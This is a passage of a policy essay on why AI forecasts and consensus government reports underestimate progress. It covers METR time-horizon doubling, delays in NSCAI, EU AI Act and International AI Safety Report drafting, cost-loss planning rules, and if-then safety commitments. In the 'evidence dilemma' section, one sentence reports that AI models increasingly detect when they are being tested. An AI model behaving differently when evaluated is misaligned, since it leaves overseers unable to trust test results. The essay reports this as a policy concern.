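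Nor does expecting continuity always mean expecting little change. Extending a trend is also a forecast of continuity, and for AI it has often meant predicting very fast growth. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the system completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest was about an hour and had been doubling roughly every seven months. A forecaster looking 20 months ahead could have made three different continuity forecasts:

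- **The same level:** 1 hour.
- **The same gain,** half an hour every seven months: about 2.4 hours.
- **The same doubling:** 2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours.

In November 2026 METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours. The group had switched to new, harder tasks, so the comparison is rough, but even the highest of the three forecasts was much too low.

Exponential trends do end, and past doublings don't show when. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) models progress as the product of two technologies, the underlying language model and its training in reasoning. New technologies tend to improve fastest when they are introduced, so a series of them can produce what looks like a single exponential curve. On this model, METR's trend continues only as long as researchers keep making breakthroughs of similar importance, so anyone who extends the curve is also predicting those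 breakthroughs.

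## Why government reports written by consensus fall behind

When a capability doubles every few months, a report that was accurate when its authors stopped collecting evidence can be badly out of date by the time it is published. Official consensus reports are especially prone to this because they take months to draft and clear, they rely on published research and on surveys that may be years old, and every contributor has to accept the wording. Their authors also tend to fear raising a false alarm more than failing to give a warning.

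### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose the time horizon of the best AI systems doubles every *D* months, and the newest evidence in a report is *L* months old. The true horizon is then 2^(*L*/*D*) times the one in the report.

METR's estimate of *D* in March 2025 was about seven months. In November 2026 METR's researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at 3.6 months, which means growth of about ten times a year. If the evidence is nine months old, the report understates the horizon by a factor of

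2^(9/7) ≈ 2.4 at the slower rate, and 2^(9/3.6) = 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7 at the faster one.

| Age of the evidence | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 times too low | 1.5 times too low |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 9 months | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| 21 months | 8 | 57 |

The last row describes a report with nine-month-old evidence that officials still consult a year after publication.

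In March 2025, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about an hour. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by mid-January 2026 it was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic released that model in November, so a report published in December 2025 with the March figure would have understated the horizon by a factor of about five. That is close to the error in the right-hand column, although METR's published estimate of the doubling time was seven months at the time.

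The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Because the effect of delay depends only on the doubling time, a 10 percent error in it would change the factor of 5.7 to between 4.8 and 6.9.

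A more serious doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates are 33 times the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times the horizon on Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's extrapolated trend. If Naam is right, a nine-month delay leaves a report on how companies use AI less out of date than a report on what AI can do in tests.

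### Where the months go

Final clearance, which took six to eight weeks for two such reports, is only part of the delay. Writing on the *International AI Safety Report* ended on 5 December 2024, and the British government published it on 29 January 2025. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) circulated a draft citing web pages its staff had opened in mid-January 2021, and its members approved the final text on 1 March.

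Official writers can face a longer delay before they see any results. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and published its results in March 2023, seven months later. If a report cited those results as soon as they came out and then took two months to clear, its evidence would be nine months old on publication day. A committee that accepts only peer-reviewed research has to wait even longer.

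Surveys add their own delay. The survey that the White House council cited in October 2016 dated from 2012 and 2013, before AlphaGo and most of the progress in image recognition. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues were still using Grace's survey of October 2023. In the 14 months between August 2022 and October 2023, researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, so an official who cited the older survey at the end of 2023 would have reported a view the field no longer held.

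### Agreed wording and the fear of crying wolf

A committee can reach agreement by making a statement so broad that nobody objects to it. The *International AI Safety Report* said in January 2025 that progress in the coming months and years could be anything from slow to extremely rapid. Every contributor could agree to that, and no event could prove it wrong, but a minister can't tell from it which outcome to prepare for.

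A group can also reach consensus by leaving out what its members dispute. The best-documented example comes from climate science. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) examines how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projected sea levels in its 2007 assessment. New observations showed that parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than the available models allowed. IPCC scientists considered publishing several rough estimates, or calling their figure a probable lower bound. In the end they did not forecast faster ice flow and assumed that the flow would stay roughly constant, which amounts to extending the same yearly loss. They projected a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100.

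Soon after the IPCC's 2007 report, individual scientists published estimates of sea-level rise of up to two metres. Their papers had missed the IPCC's deadline, though the writing team had seen some of the results. In 2021 the IPCC put the top of its likely range for the highest emissions at about one metre, so it now judges its 2007 range to have been too low. Nobody can check either figure against measured sea levels until much later in the century.

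Brysse and colleagues found that the IPCC had more often predicted too little change than too much. In 2001, for example, it projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but the measured rise from 1993 to 2006 was 3.3 millimetres a year. Compromise alone would not explain this pattern, since a committee that settles on the middle view should be too high about as often as too low. Brysse and colleagues call the tendency "erring on the side of least drama". In their view, scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one, and public attacks reinforce the habit.

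One such attack followed a NASA warning in February 1992 that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The chemistry was sound, but the late winter was unexpectedly warm and no hole formed. *The Washington Times* accused the agency of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman promised not to put out another press release until there was "a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues know of no comparable case in which environmentalists attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told them that scientists' best guesses about future climate were often more pessimistic than the ones they put in the IPCC's reports.

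The climate evidence has limits. The IPCC's first assessment predicted too much warming and sea-level rise, and its later temperature projections were about right. The reviews that Brysse and colleagues rely on also share much of their data. The IPCC has also raised a false alarm, stating that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. It withdrew the statement in 2010, after a scandal that led to an outside review of its procedures. The scandal does support Brysse and colleagues' explanation, since the IPCC never faced comparable trouble for underestimating sea-level rise.

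AI researchers have similar reasons for restraint, because early enthusiasts embarrassed the field. When the White House council warned readers about past forecasting mistakes, it listed only predictions that had been too bold.

### GPT-3 in two American reports

Congress and the executive branch chose NSCAI's 15 members, and Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021) records that they approved their final report unanimously. In NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, the chapter that introduces the technology, they cited OpenAI's GPT-3 paper and wrote that few people five years earlier would have predicted text "almost indistinguishable from human prose".

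OpenAI had released that paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), nine months earlier. The paper reported that GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do many other tasks without further training for each one.

NSCAI listed the limitations of machine learning two footnotes before it cited the paper. It wrote that systems were trained for narrow tasks and could not generalise to related problems, and that they needed large amounts of labelled data. GPT-3 was strong evidence against both points, since it had learned from unlabelled text and could switch between tasks on request. The list was still a fair description of most AI products then on sale.

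NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) described breakthroughs towards more general AI as "decades away", almost the same words the White House council used in 2016. According to a table in the draft, recent language systems could answer questions, write from context and generate code from spoken or written descriptions. NSCAI therefore had the evidence in time but did not revise its view of AI to fit it, so publishing faster would not have helped.

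Other parts of its assessment have held up better. It predicted no slowdown in AI, and it warned that putting AI to use is "a slog even after the science is settled". It said the most capable systems lacked common sense, which was reasonable for GPT-3, but two years later GPT-4 matched people on a widely used test of common sense about everyday situations.

In April 2021 the National Intelligence Council, the US intelligence community's long-range forecasting body, released *Global Trends 2040*, the seventh in a series that had appeared every four years since 1997. Its section on AI does not mention language models. The section includes a chart of machine intelligence from 1970 to 2060 that lists aircraft autopilots, spam filters, facial recognition and self-driving cars under the heading "perform one specific task". GPT-3 did not fit that category or the only other one, general AI, whose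 arrival is marked "unclear".

The council expected AI to benefit almost every part of life by 2040, and it observed that the time from developing a technology to retiring it was shrinking from decades to years. It also said it was not trying to make a specific prediction. But it did not mention in its AI section that by 2021 a single system could already translate, summarise and write computer code. The next edition was due in 2025, but it had not come out by that August, when the director of national intelligence closed the group that prepared the series.

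Consensus is a weak explanation for the omission of language models from *Global Trends 2040*. The National Intelligence Council describes the report as its own perspective, not the coordinated view of the intelligence agencies. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence needed the agreement of all its members and still gave a better account of language models. The council's very broad subject and four-year timetable are more likely reasons for the omission.

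### How general-purpose models entered the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, eleven months after OpenAI released its paper on GPT-3. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, so software for ranking job applicants counted as high-risk and a spam filter did not. GPT-3 had no single intended purpose, so the scheme had no obvious place for it. The Commission foresaw convincing chatbots and fake videos, and wanted people to be told when they were dealing with either, but it wrote no rules for a model that could serve as the basis for thousands of products.

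| Date | Step | Treatment of general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission's proposal | No specific rules |
| November 2021 | Slovenia's draft for the member states | Named, but mostly left outside the rules |
| December 2022 | Member states' agreed position | Some high-risk duties, with details to follow in a later act |
| June 2023 | European Parliament's position | Specific duties for developers of "foundation models" |
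| December 2023 | Political agreement | Duties for all such models, and stricter ones for the most powerful |
| August 2024 | Act in force | Developers have a year to prepare |
| August 2025 | Duties start to apply | Fines possible from August 2026 |

Slovenia circulated its draft a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT was not the reason legislators first took up the subject. The member states agreed their position six days after the release, but they had done the work beforehand. They left the details to a later act so that governments that disagreed about them could support the same text. ChatGPT had more influence on the European Parliament, which adopted much fuller rules the following June.

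By late 2023 every government involved knew what language models could do, and the obstacle was a conflict of interests. France, Germany and Italy wanted developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct, partly to protect young European companies. Legislators compromised by presuming that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 30 times as many as GPT-3 took. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

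The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply a little over five years after OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper. The European Commission proposed the Act 11 months after the paper, negotiations took about 32 months, and formal adoption and preparation took another 20. A law should take longer than a report because it binds companies for years. Still, the negotiators had to add a chapter because the original proposal was designed around narrow AI.

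### The International AI Safety Report and o3

Governments at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led the 96 experts who wrote the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated its advisory panel, but the writers had full discretion over the content.

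OpenAI announced test results for o3 on 20 December 2024, fifteen days after work on the report's text had ended. In a signed note at the front of the report, Bengio wrote that o3 was significantly stronger than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. He said it had achieved a breakthrough on one reasoning test, which many experts, himself included, had until recently thought out of reach. He asked readers to remember that AI had improved since his colleagues assessed its risks, but added that nobody had published evidence about o3's abilities in the real world.

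The evidence was 55 days old at publication. With a seven-month doubling time, the formula gives an understatement of only about 1.2 times. During those 55 days, however, the best score on FrontierMath rose from about 2 percent to about 25 percent. The formula assumes steady growth, so it can greatly underestimate the effect of a short delay that happens to include a large advance.

Bengio's team then began publishing updates between full editions. The first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, on capabilities and their implications for risk, came out in October 2025. A second, mainly on risk management, followed in November. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio wanted to give decision-makers timely information before the next full edition, which appeared in February 2026.

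Because of the October update, readers waited nine months and then four for a new account of what AI could do, instead of about twelve. At METR's seven-month doubling time, the horizon grows 2.4-fold in nine months and 1.5-fold in four. At the 3.6-month doubling time, it grows 5.7-fold and 2.2-fold. The updates reduced the delay, but even four months is longer than the latest doubling time.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so governments that act early may lock in ineffective measures, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm.

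### What consensus is good for

Waiting can filter out hype, as it did with o3. When OpenAI publicly released the model in April 2025, Epoch AI measured a score of about 10 percent on FrontierMath, less than half what OpenAI had reported in December. OpenAI's test had probably used more computing power. A panel that had rewritten its findings over Christmas would have overstated the public model's performance but been right about the direction of progress.

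Agreement between people who usually disagree also carries weight with governments. Ministers from Britain and France wrote a joint foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*. NSCAI's *Final Report* could point out that Congress had already enacted several of the commission's earlier recommendations. A small group can react much faster, as the AI Futures Project did when it revised its dates twice in a year, but a finance ministry cannot rewrite its plans that often.

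Combining opinions can also improve accuracy. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median forecast was clearly more accurate than the typical individual's. But committees bargain over a text instead of calculating a median, and bargaining can reduce accuracy. In the same tournament, discussion led the experts to reduce their forecasts of AI spending, which were already too low.

Abolishing committees would not have removed the errors. The Hypermind forecasters of 2021 worked for prize money and did not have to agree with anybody, but they still greatly underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark. Consensus adds months of delay and a preference for undramatic wording to mistakes that individual experts were already making.

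### Remedies

Stating a cut-off date for evidence takes almost no effort. The *International AI Safety Report* states its cut-off date, so readers can work out how old the evidence is. If a report also gives the recent growth rate, readers can update a figure with the formula above. This method fails when a sudden advance follows the cut-off, as o3 did.

Frequent updates suit a fast-moving subject. NSCAI's members compared assessing AI at a single moment to catching lightning in a bottle, and they issued interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020. But frequent updates can also respond to noise. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after METR had estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, she judged her forecast much too conservative. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from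 5.3 to 66 hours. Its November figure of up to 27 hours, though measured on harder tasks, suggests that her original forecast was about right. An official who had sharply raised the forecast in March might have overshot.

Probability ranges would have helped here. Cotra had given a 60 percent chance to a result between about 15 and 40 hours, so the March news required no revision. But a range can also mislead. The IPCC's 2007 range for sea level left out the process that scientists understood least, so it looked more certain than it was. If contributors cannot agree on a number for such a process, they could at least call their figure a lower bound, as some IPCC authors considered doing. NSCAI could also have replaced "decades away" with probabilities for 2030 and 2040, which later readers could score.

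Publishing dissent removes the need for wording that every contributor can sign. It can also make reports faster. Bengio's note on o3 carried only his name and could cover events from the same month, including a model that DeepSeek had released nine days before publication. Signed minority views would also let later readers see which experts had been right. However, ministers may quote whichever opinion suits them, which is harder when a panel publishes a single view.

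None of these remedies shortens the time a company takes to publish a model's results after finishing the model. For GPT-4, this took seven months, several times as long as the final clearance of either NSCAI's report or Bengio's. Official writers could start sooner if companies showed them results in advance. Britain's AI Security Institute, which helps run the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, has tested several models before release, but a panel that relies on published evidence cannot use findings the institute must keep confidential.

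## Whether underestimating or overestimating AI costs more

Committees that fear a false alarm more than a missed warning tend to understate AI progress. That fear makes sense only if false alarms do more damage. When an error in one direction does more harm than an equal error in the other, the most likely outcome may not be the best one to plan for.

### The best level to plan for

Suppose that a government must prepare for some level of AI capability. Every unit by which it underestimates the true level costs *u*, and every unit by which it overestimates costs *o*. If it plans for one more unit, it saves *u* when the true level turns out to be above the plan and wastes *o* when the true level is below it. Let *F* be the probability that the true level is below the plan. The government should keep raising the plan until the two effects balance:

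*u*(1 − *F*) = *oF*, and therefore *F* = *u* / (*u* + *o*).

If both errors do equal harm, *F* is one half and the government should plan for the median. If underestimates do four times as much harm as overestimates (*u* = 4 and *o* = 1), it should plan for the 80th percentile.

A hypothetical forecast of the time horizon of AI systems shows how much this matters. Suppose next year's figure has a 20 percent chance of being 10 hours, a 35 percent chance of being 20 hours, a 20 percent chance of being 40 hours, a 15 percent chance of being 80 hours and a 10 percent chance of being 160 hours. The median is 20 hours and the 80th percentile is 80 hours.

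| Planned level | Average cost, *u* = 1 and *o* = 1 | Average cost, *u* = 4 and *o* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 35 | 140 |
| 20 hours | 29 | 110 |
| 40 hours | 31 | 85 |
| 80 hours | 51 | 75 |
| 160 hours | 115 | 115 |

With the higher loss assigned to underestimating, planning for the median leads to almost 50% more loss than planning for 80 hours. But planning for the most extreme outcome leads to more loss than either.

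*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2015) derives the same rule for people who use weather forecasts, such as grid operators deciding how much reserve power to hold. The rule assumes that losses rise in proportion to the error. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) explains that if losses rise with the square of the error, the best forecast is a different statistic, called an expectile. Damage from AI could also jump at a threshold, for example when a system first becomes able to guide a novice through making a weapon. The rule is therefore a better guide to the direction of the adjustment than to its exact size.

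### When a precaution is worth its cost

Many decisions are a choice between acting and not acting. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L*, and the harmful event has probability *p*, then doing nothing costs *pL* on average. The precaution pays when

*p* > *C* / *L*.

In the 2022 tournament, two panels that both thought an event very unlikely gave forecasts that would have justified different decisions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts gave AI an 8.6 percent chance of Olympiad gold by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3 percent. Suppose an organisation stood to lose $100 million if this happened and could protect itself for $5 million. Protection would be worth buying if the chance of gold was above 5 percent. The organisation's average loss would be $8.6 million on the experts' forecast and $2.3 million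 on the superforecasters', so only the experts' forecast would have justified the protection, which turned out to be needed.

At $1 million both panels would have advised buying the protection, and at $10 million neither would. The loss must also be avoidable. If the $5 million had protected against only half the damage, the ratio of price to avoidable loss would have doubled to 10 percent, and even the experts' figure would have been too low to justify the purchase.

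The planning rule is a series of such choices. With *u* = 4 and *o* = 1, each unit of preparation costs 1 and prevents a loss of 5, so the government should prepare for every level that AI has at least a 20 percent chance of reaching. In the invented forecast, that includes 80 hours but not 160.

### Why assessors should not shade their estimates

Experts should not raise their forecasts just because underestimates are costly, since people who use the same forecast face different costs. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues point out that if the chance of rain is 10 percent, users should protect themselves if protection costs less than 10 percent of the loss it would prevent, and the others should not. A forecaster who reports 30 percent to keep the first group safe misleads the second.

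Shading can also lead to double counting. Suppose an assessor reports the adjusted figure of 80 hours in the invented forecast as a best estimate, and a minister who does not know about the adjustment adds a safety margin and plans for 160. The average cost is then 115, slightly worse than if both had ignored the asymmetry and used the median. Nobody could later tell from the assessor's record whether an error came from poor judgment or deliberate caution.

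The cost-loss rule assumes well-calibrated forecasts, so users should correct for any known bias before applying it. If events that a panel calls 2 percent likely happen 6 percent of the time, a user with a cost-loss ratio of 5 percent should act on a 2 percent forecast. For AI, such corrections can only be rough, because few forecasts have been scored and many of the errors had the same cause.

An assessor can avoid deciding which error is worse by publishing the full forecast distribution and leaving that judgment to the decision-maker, who has to answer for the result. The usual objection is that busy readers take in only the headline. In the 2016 White House report, for example, anyone who read only the covering letter saw "very unlikely" and missed the wide range of expert dates in footnote 14.

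Skewing the headline estimate would have given readers a wrong number instead of an incomplete one. A better headline would include both the likely figure and the chance of a much higher one, such as "probably about 20 hours, with a one-in-ten chance of 160".

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes no policy recommendations, so it leaves the decision to governments. But like the first edition, it lists possible speeds of progress without probabilities, so a minister cannot apply either rule to it.

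### What underestimates have cost

The internet is a well-documented case of late safeguards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, describes how the internet's designers built it for a small community of trusted users. Warnings came early. A 1976 article reported 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 a student named Robert Tappan Morris released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It spread out of his control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of those machines within a day.

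The government prosecuted Morris, but the weaknesses remained. By 2002 so many companies and users depended on the original design that it was too late to secure it. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that consumers lose between 0.9 and 4.1 percent of GDP a year to online crime. The range is wide, and a better design would not have prevented all of these losses. The designers had also underestimated the spread of a network rather than the capabilities of AI. Still, the case shows how a safeguard that is easy to add at the start can become almost impossible to add later.

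AI now adds to the risk of cyberattacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that in one competition an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software, and that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in their attacks. In AI Digest's survey, the median forecast for the best score on a hacking benchmark at the end of 2025 was 20 points too low, so a hospital that relied on it would have prepared for weaker attackers. It remains uncertain whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

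Underestimating AI also leads to rules that fit older systems. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no provisions for general-purpose models such as GPT-3. Californian legislators made a similar mistake with SB 1047, a safety bill that covered models according to the computing power and money spent on training them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, the same month OpenAI previewed o1. Reasoning models such as o1 gain much of their ability from computing power used when they run, which a training threshold doesn't count. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to allow for replacing such a measure as well as updating the threshold.

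### What overestimates have cost

Companies lost billions of dollars on self-driving cars they later abandoned, and hospitals that had followed Hinton's advice would have worsened the shortage of radiologists. Overestimates can also lead governments to set rules too early. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan recall how the US government treated encryption software. Officials feared that it would let criminals communicate beyond the reach of the police. They restricted exports, proposed a back door in every product and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software.

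Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Officials were right that criminals would use it, but they gave too little weight to everyone else's uses, and the mistake took years to undo.

An overconfident forecast can damage credibility for decades. In 2016, the National Science and Technology Council was still using Herbert Simon's 1957 chess forecast to discount general AI. The forecast was the first example in the council's warning against excessive optimism about AI.

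The best example of a race that began with an overestimate is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when US intelligence agencies greatly overestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would soon have. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the gap. In September 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet total at 10 to 25 launchers. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, though rivalry between its armed services also contributed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists competitive pressure among the forces that make every kind of AI risk worse. It is harder to show that exaggerated forecasts cause that pressure, because AI companies also compete over real abilities.

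### The evidence dilemma

Governments seldom know the probabilities needed to apply the two rules, and waiting to learn them carries its own risk. Bengio's team called this the "evidence dilemma" in the first *International AI Safety Report* and warned that if capabilities leap ahead while a government waits, reducing the harm may become impossible.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's researchers try to resolve the dilemma by sorting risks. When the possible harm is severe, they reject waiting for conclusive evidence, though they accept that early measures are more likely to backfire. They defer risks when they need more evidence about the relevant capabilities, and expect to see these risks coming in time, provided that safety research speeds up along with everything else.

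The record of AI forecasting gives reason to doubt that expectation. Someone who shared the superforecasters' median date of 2035 for an AI winning Olympiad gold would have put off work on any problem that depended on that level of mathematical reasoning, and would have started ten years late.

Evidence may also arrive too slowly to be useful. Anthropic (2026) supported a long laboratory trial to learn whether its models could give dangerous help with biology. The results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. AI models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a good test result is less reassuring than it used to be.

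*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a government that insists on strong evidence before it acts can make that evidence harder to gather. Bommasani and colleagues recommend policies that mainly produce information: public disclosure by companies, testing by outsiders, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents. These measures are far less burdensome than a ban and improve the next forecast, so they are worth having even if harm is quite unlikely.

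Bommasani and colleagues add that evidence can include predictions as well as observed harm. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty. This example supports acting on predictions about AI, but only up to a point, because climate scientists could rely on well-understood physics and AI forecasters have nothing comparable.

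### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is meant to avoid the argument about when AI will reach a given capability. The developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if they are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, works through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The "if" is a model that could advise a person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person has a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. The "then" is that determined users must reliably fail to get such advice from the model, and terrorists must be very unlikely to be able to steal the model.

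People who expect this capability soon can support the commitment because they expect it to bring safeguards soon, while those who think the capability is decades away can accept the commitment because it requires little beyond testing until then.

Dates still matter, however, because safeguards take time to build. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the "then" applies when a model comes near the dangerous level. The size of the buffer depends on a forecast. If a safeguard takes *T* months to prepare and the capability doubles every *D* months, work must start when the capability is at

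1 / 2^(*T*/*D*)

of the dangerous level. For a safeguard that takes 18 months, that is about a sixth of the dangerous level if the doubling time is seven months, and one thirty-second if it is 3.6 months. A developer who assumes seven months when the true figure is 3.6 will start with only about nine months left and finish about nine months late. METR's time horizon, the source of both doubling times, is only a loose guide to dangerous abilities, but any fast-growing capability would cause the same problem.

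Anthropic adopted the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In May 2025 the policy led Anthropic to block dangerous biological and chemical requests more strictly for its most capable model, although the company could not establish that the model had crossed the policy's threshold. This fits the cost-loss rule, because the possible loss was very large and Anthropic describes the cost as reasonable.

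The thresholds worked less well as a signal to others. Anthropic found them "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, and evidence that a model might have crossed one did not lead other companies or governments to act. Safeguards at higher levels would also cost much more. A security standard meant to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible", according to a RAND report that Anthropic quotes.

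In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. A company that pauses alone bears the whole cost of pausing but prevents only part of the loss, because its rivals continue. Its ratio of cost to avoidable loss is therefore much higher than the ratio for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) accordingly lists its recommendations for the industry separately from the company's own plans. Karnofsky had warned in 2024 that voluntary commitments would not be enough in the long run.

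### Resilience or early restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather prepare society for misuse than restrict AI models in advance. Nuclear non-proliferation had some success because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best. If restrictions delay misuse by only months, governments should focus on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Against biological attacks, that includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. Against cyberattacks, it includes paying people who report software flaws, and testing schools, hospitals and power grids as thoroughly as technology companies test themselves.

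Resilience is especially useful when forecasts are unreliable, because part of the spending helps under any forecast. A hospital with better defences is safer from ordinary criminals even if AI progress stops tomorrow. There is also historical support for Kapoor and Narayanan's position, since automatic tools have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and defenders adopted them too.

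They concede that such transitions are painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also admit that resilience requires money and cooperation from many bodies, and that the US government has been poor at providing either. A few months may matter more than they suggest if defenders use the time to fix flaws that a new model can find. They accept that testing models before release could help in this way. Recovery is also not possible from every harm. As Grey and Segerie observe, nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe and do better next time.

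### Reversibility and lead time

The costlier error depends on the decision:

| Decision | Cost if the forecast of AI progress is too high | Cost if it is too low | Costlier error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work | People wait for the benefits | Nobody can recall the weights | Too low |
| How well to defend hospitals and power grids | Some money spent early | Attackers get in first | Too low |
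| Whether to require reports of AI incidents | Modest paperwork | Officials miss early signs | Too low |
| How many radiologists to train | A shortage that takes years to correct | Some specialists need other work | Too high |
| Whether to build driverless taxis at scale | Billions in write-offs | A late start in the market | Usually too high |

A company that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but it cannot take them back once it has. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, uses the phrase "radical optionality" for policies that keep choices open in this way. But reversibility does not always favour those who expect rapid progress. A hospital that closes its radiology training cannot quickly undo the decision, because new specialists take years to train. It would do better to keep training radiologists while monitoring what the software can do.

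The cost-loss rule is hard to apply to very large losses. If the loss from a catastrophe would be 10,000 times the cost of a precaution, the rule advises taking the precaution at any probability above 0.01 percent, and no forecaster can tell 0.01 percent from 0.001 percent. Taken literally, the rule could justify almost any precaution. Precautions may also do large and lasting harm. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that licensing AI models would permanently expand the government's power over what people may build and publish. A fair calculation has to include that possibility in *C*.

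### Whether the right policy is the same either way

In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council suggested that the government could largely set this question aside. It wrote that the right policies for the near to medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified. It reasoned that the best way to prepare for distant risks was to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, while funding some research on the longer term.

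Two forecasts of the chance of harm lead to the same decision about a measure if both are above the ratio of its cost to the loss it could prevent, or both are below it. Suppose the chance of great harm is 20 percent if the fears are justified and 0.5 percent if they are not. A measure that costs 0.1 percent of the preventable loss is worth taking in both cases, but one that costs 5 percent is worth taking only if the fears are justified. The council's claim should therefore hold only for cheap measures.

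Opinion now divides roughly along these lines. Kapoor and Narayanan find that people who see AI as a normal technology and people who don't both support transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but the two groups disagree about costly restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI is a normal technology. Bommasani and colleagues do not know whether the most alarming analyses are right, but write that if they are, the cost of inaction is "extremely high". Both judgments can be correct, and together they contradict the council's claim as a guide to policy today.

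It was a better guide in 2016, when no system came close to the feared abilities, so the government lost little by putting off expensive restrictions. Measures that take a long time to put in place were an exception even then. If protecting a model from the most capable foreign states takes many years, an early start was worth much more in the world where the fears were justified.

The council's advice also fits poorly with its claim. It asked a subcommittee to watch for milestones, which is useful only if the subcommittee's reports could change what the government does. But the council did not tie a policy change to any of the warning signs researchers had suggested to it, so when some appeared, officials had no instructions to follow.
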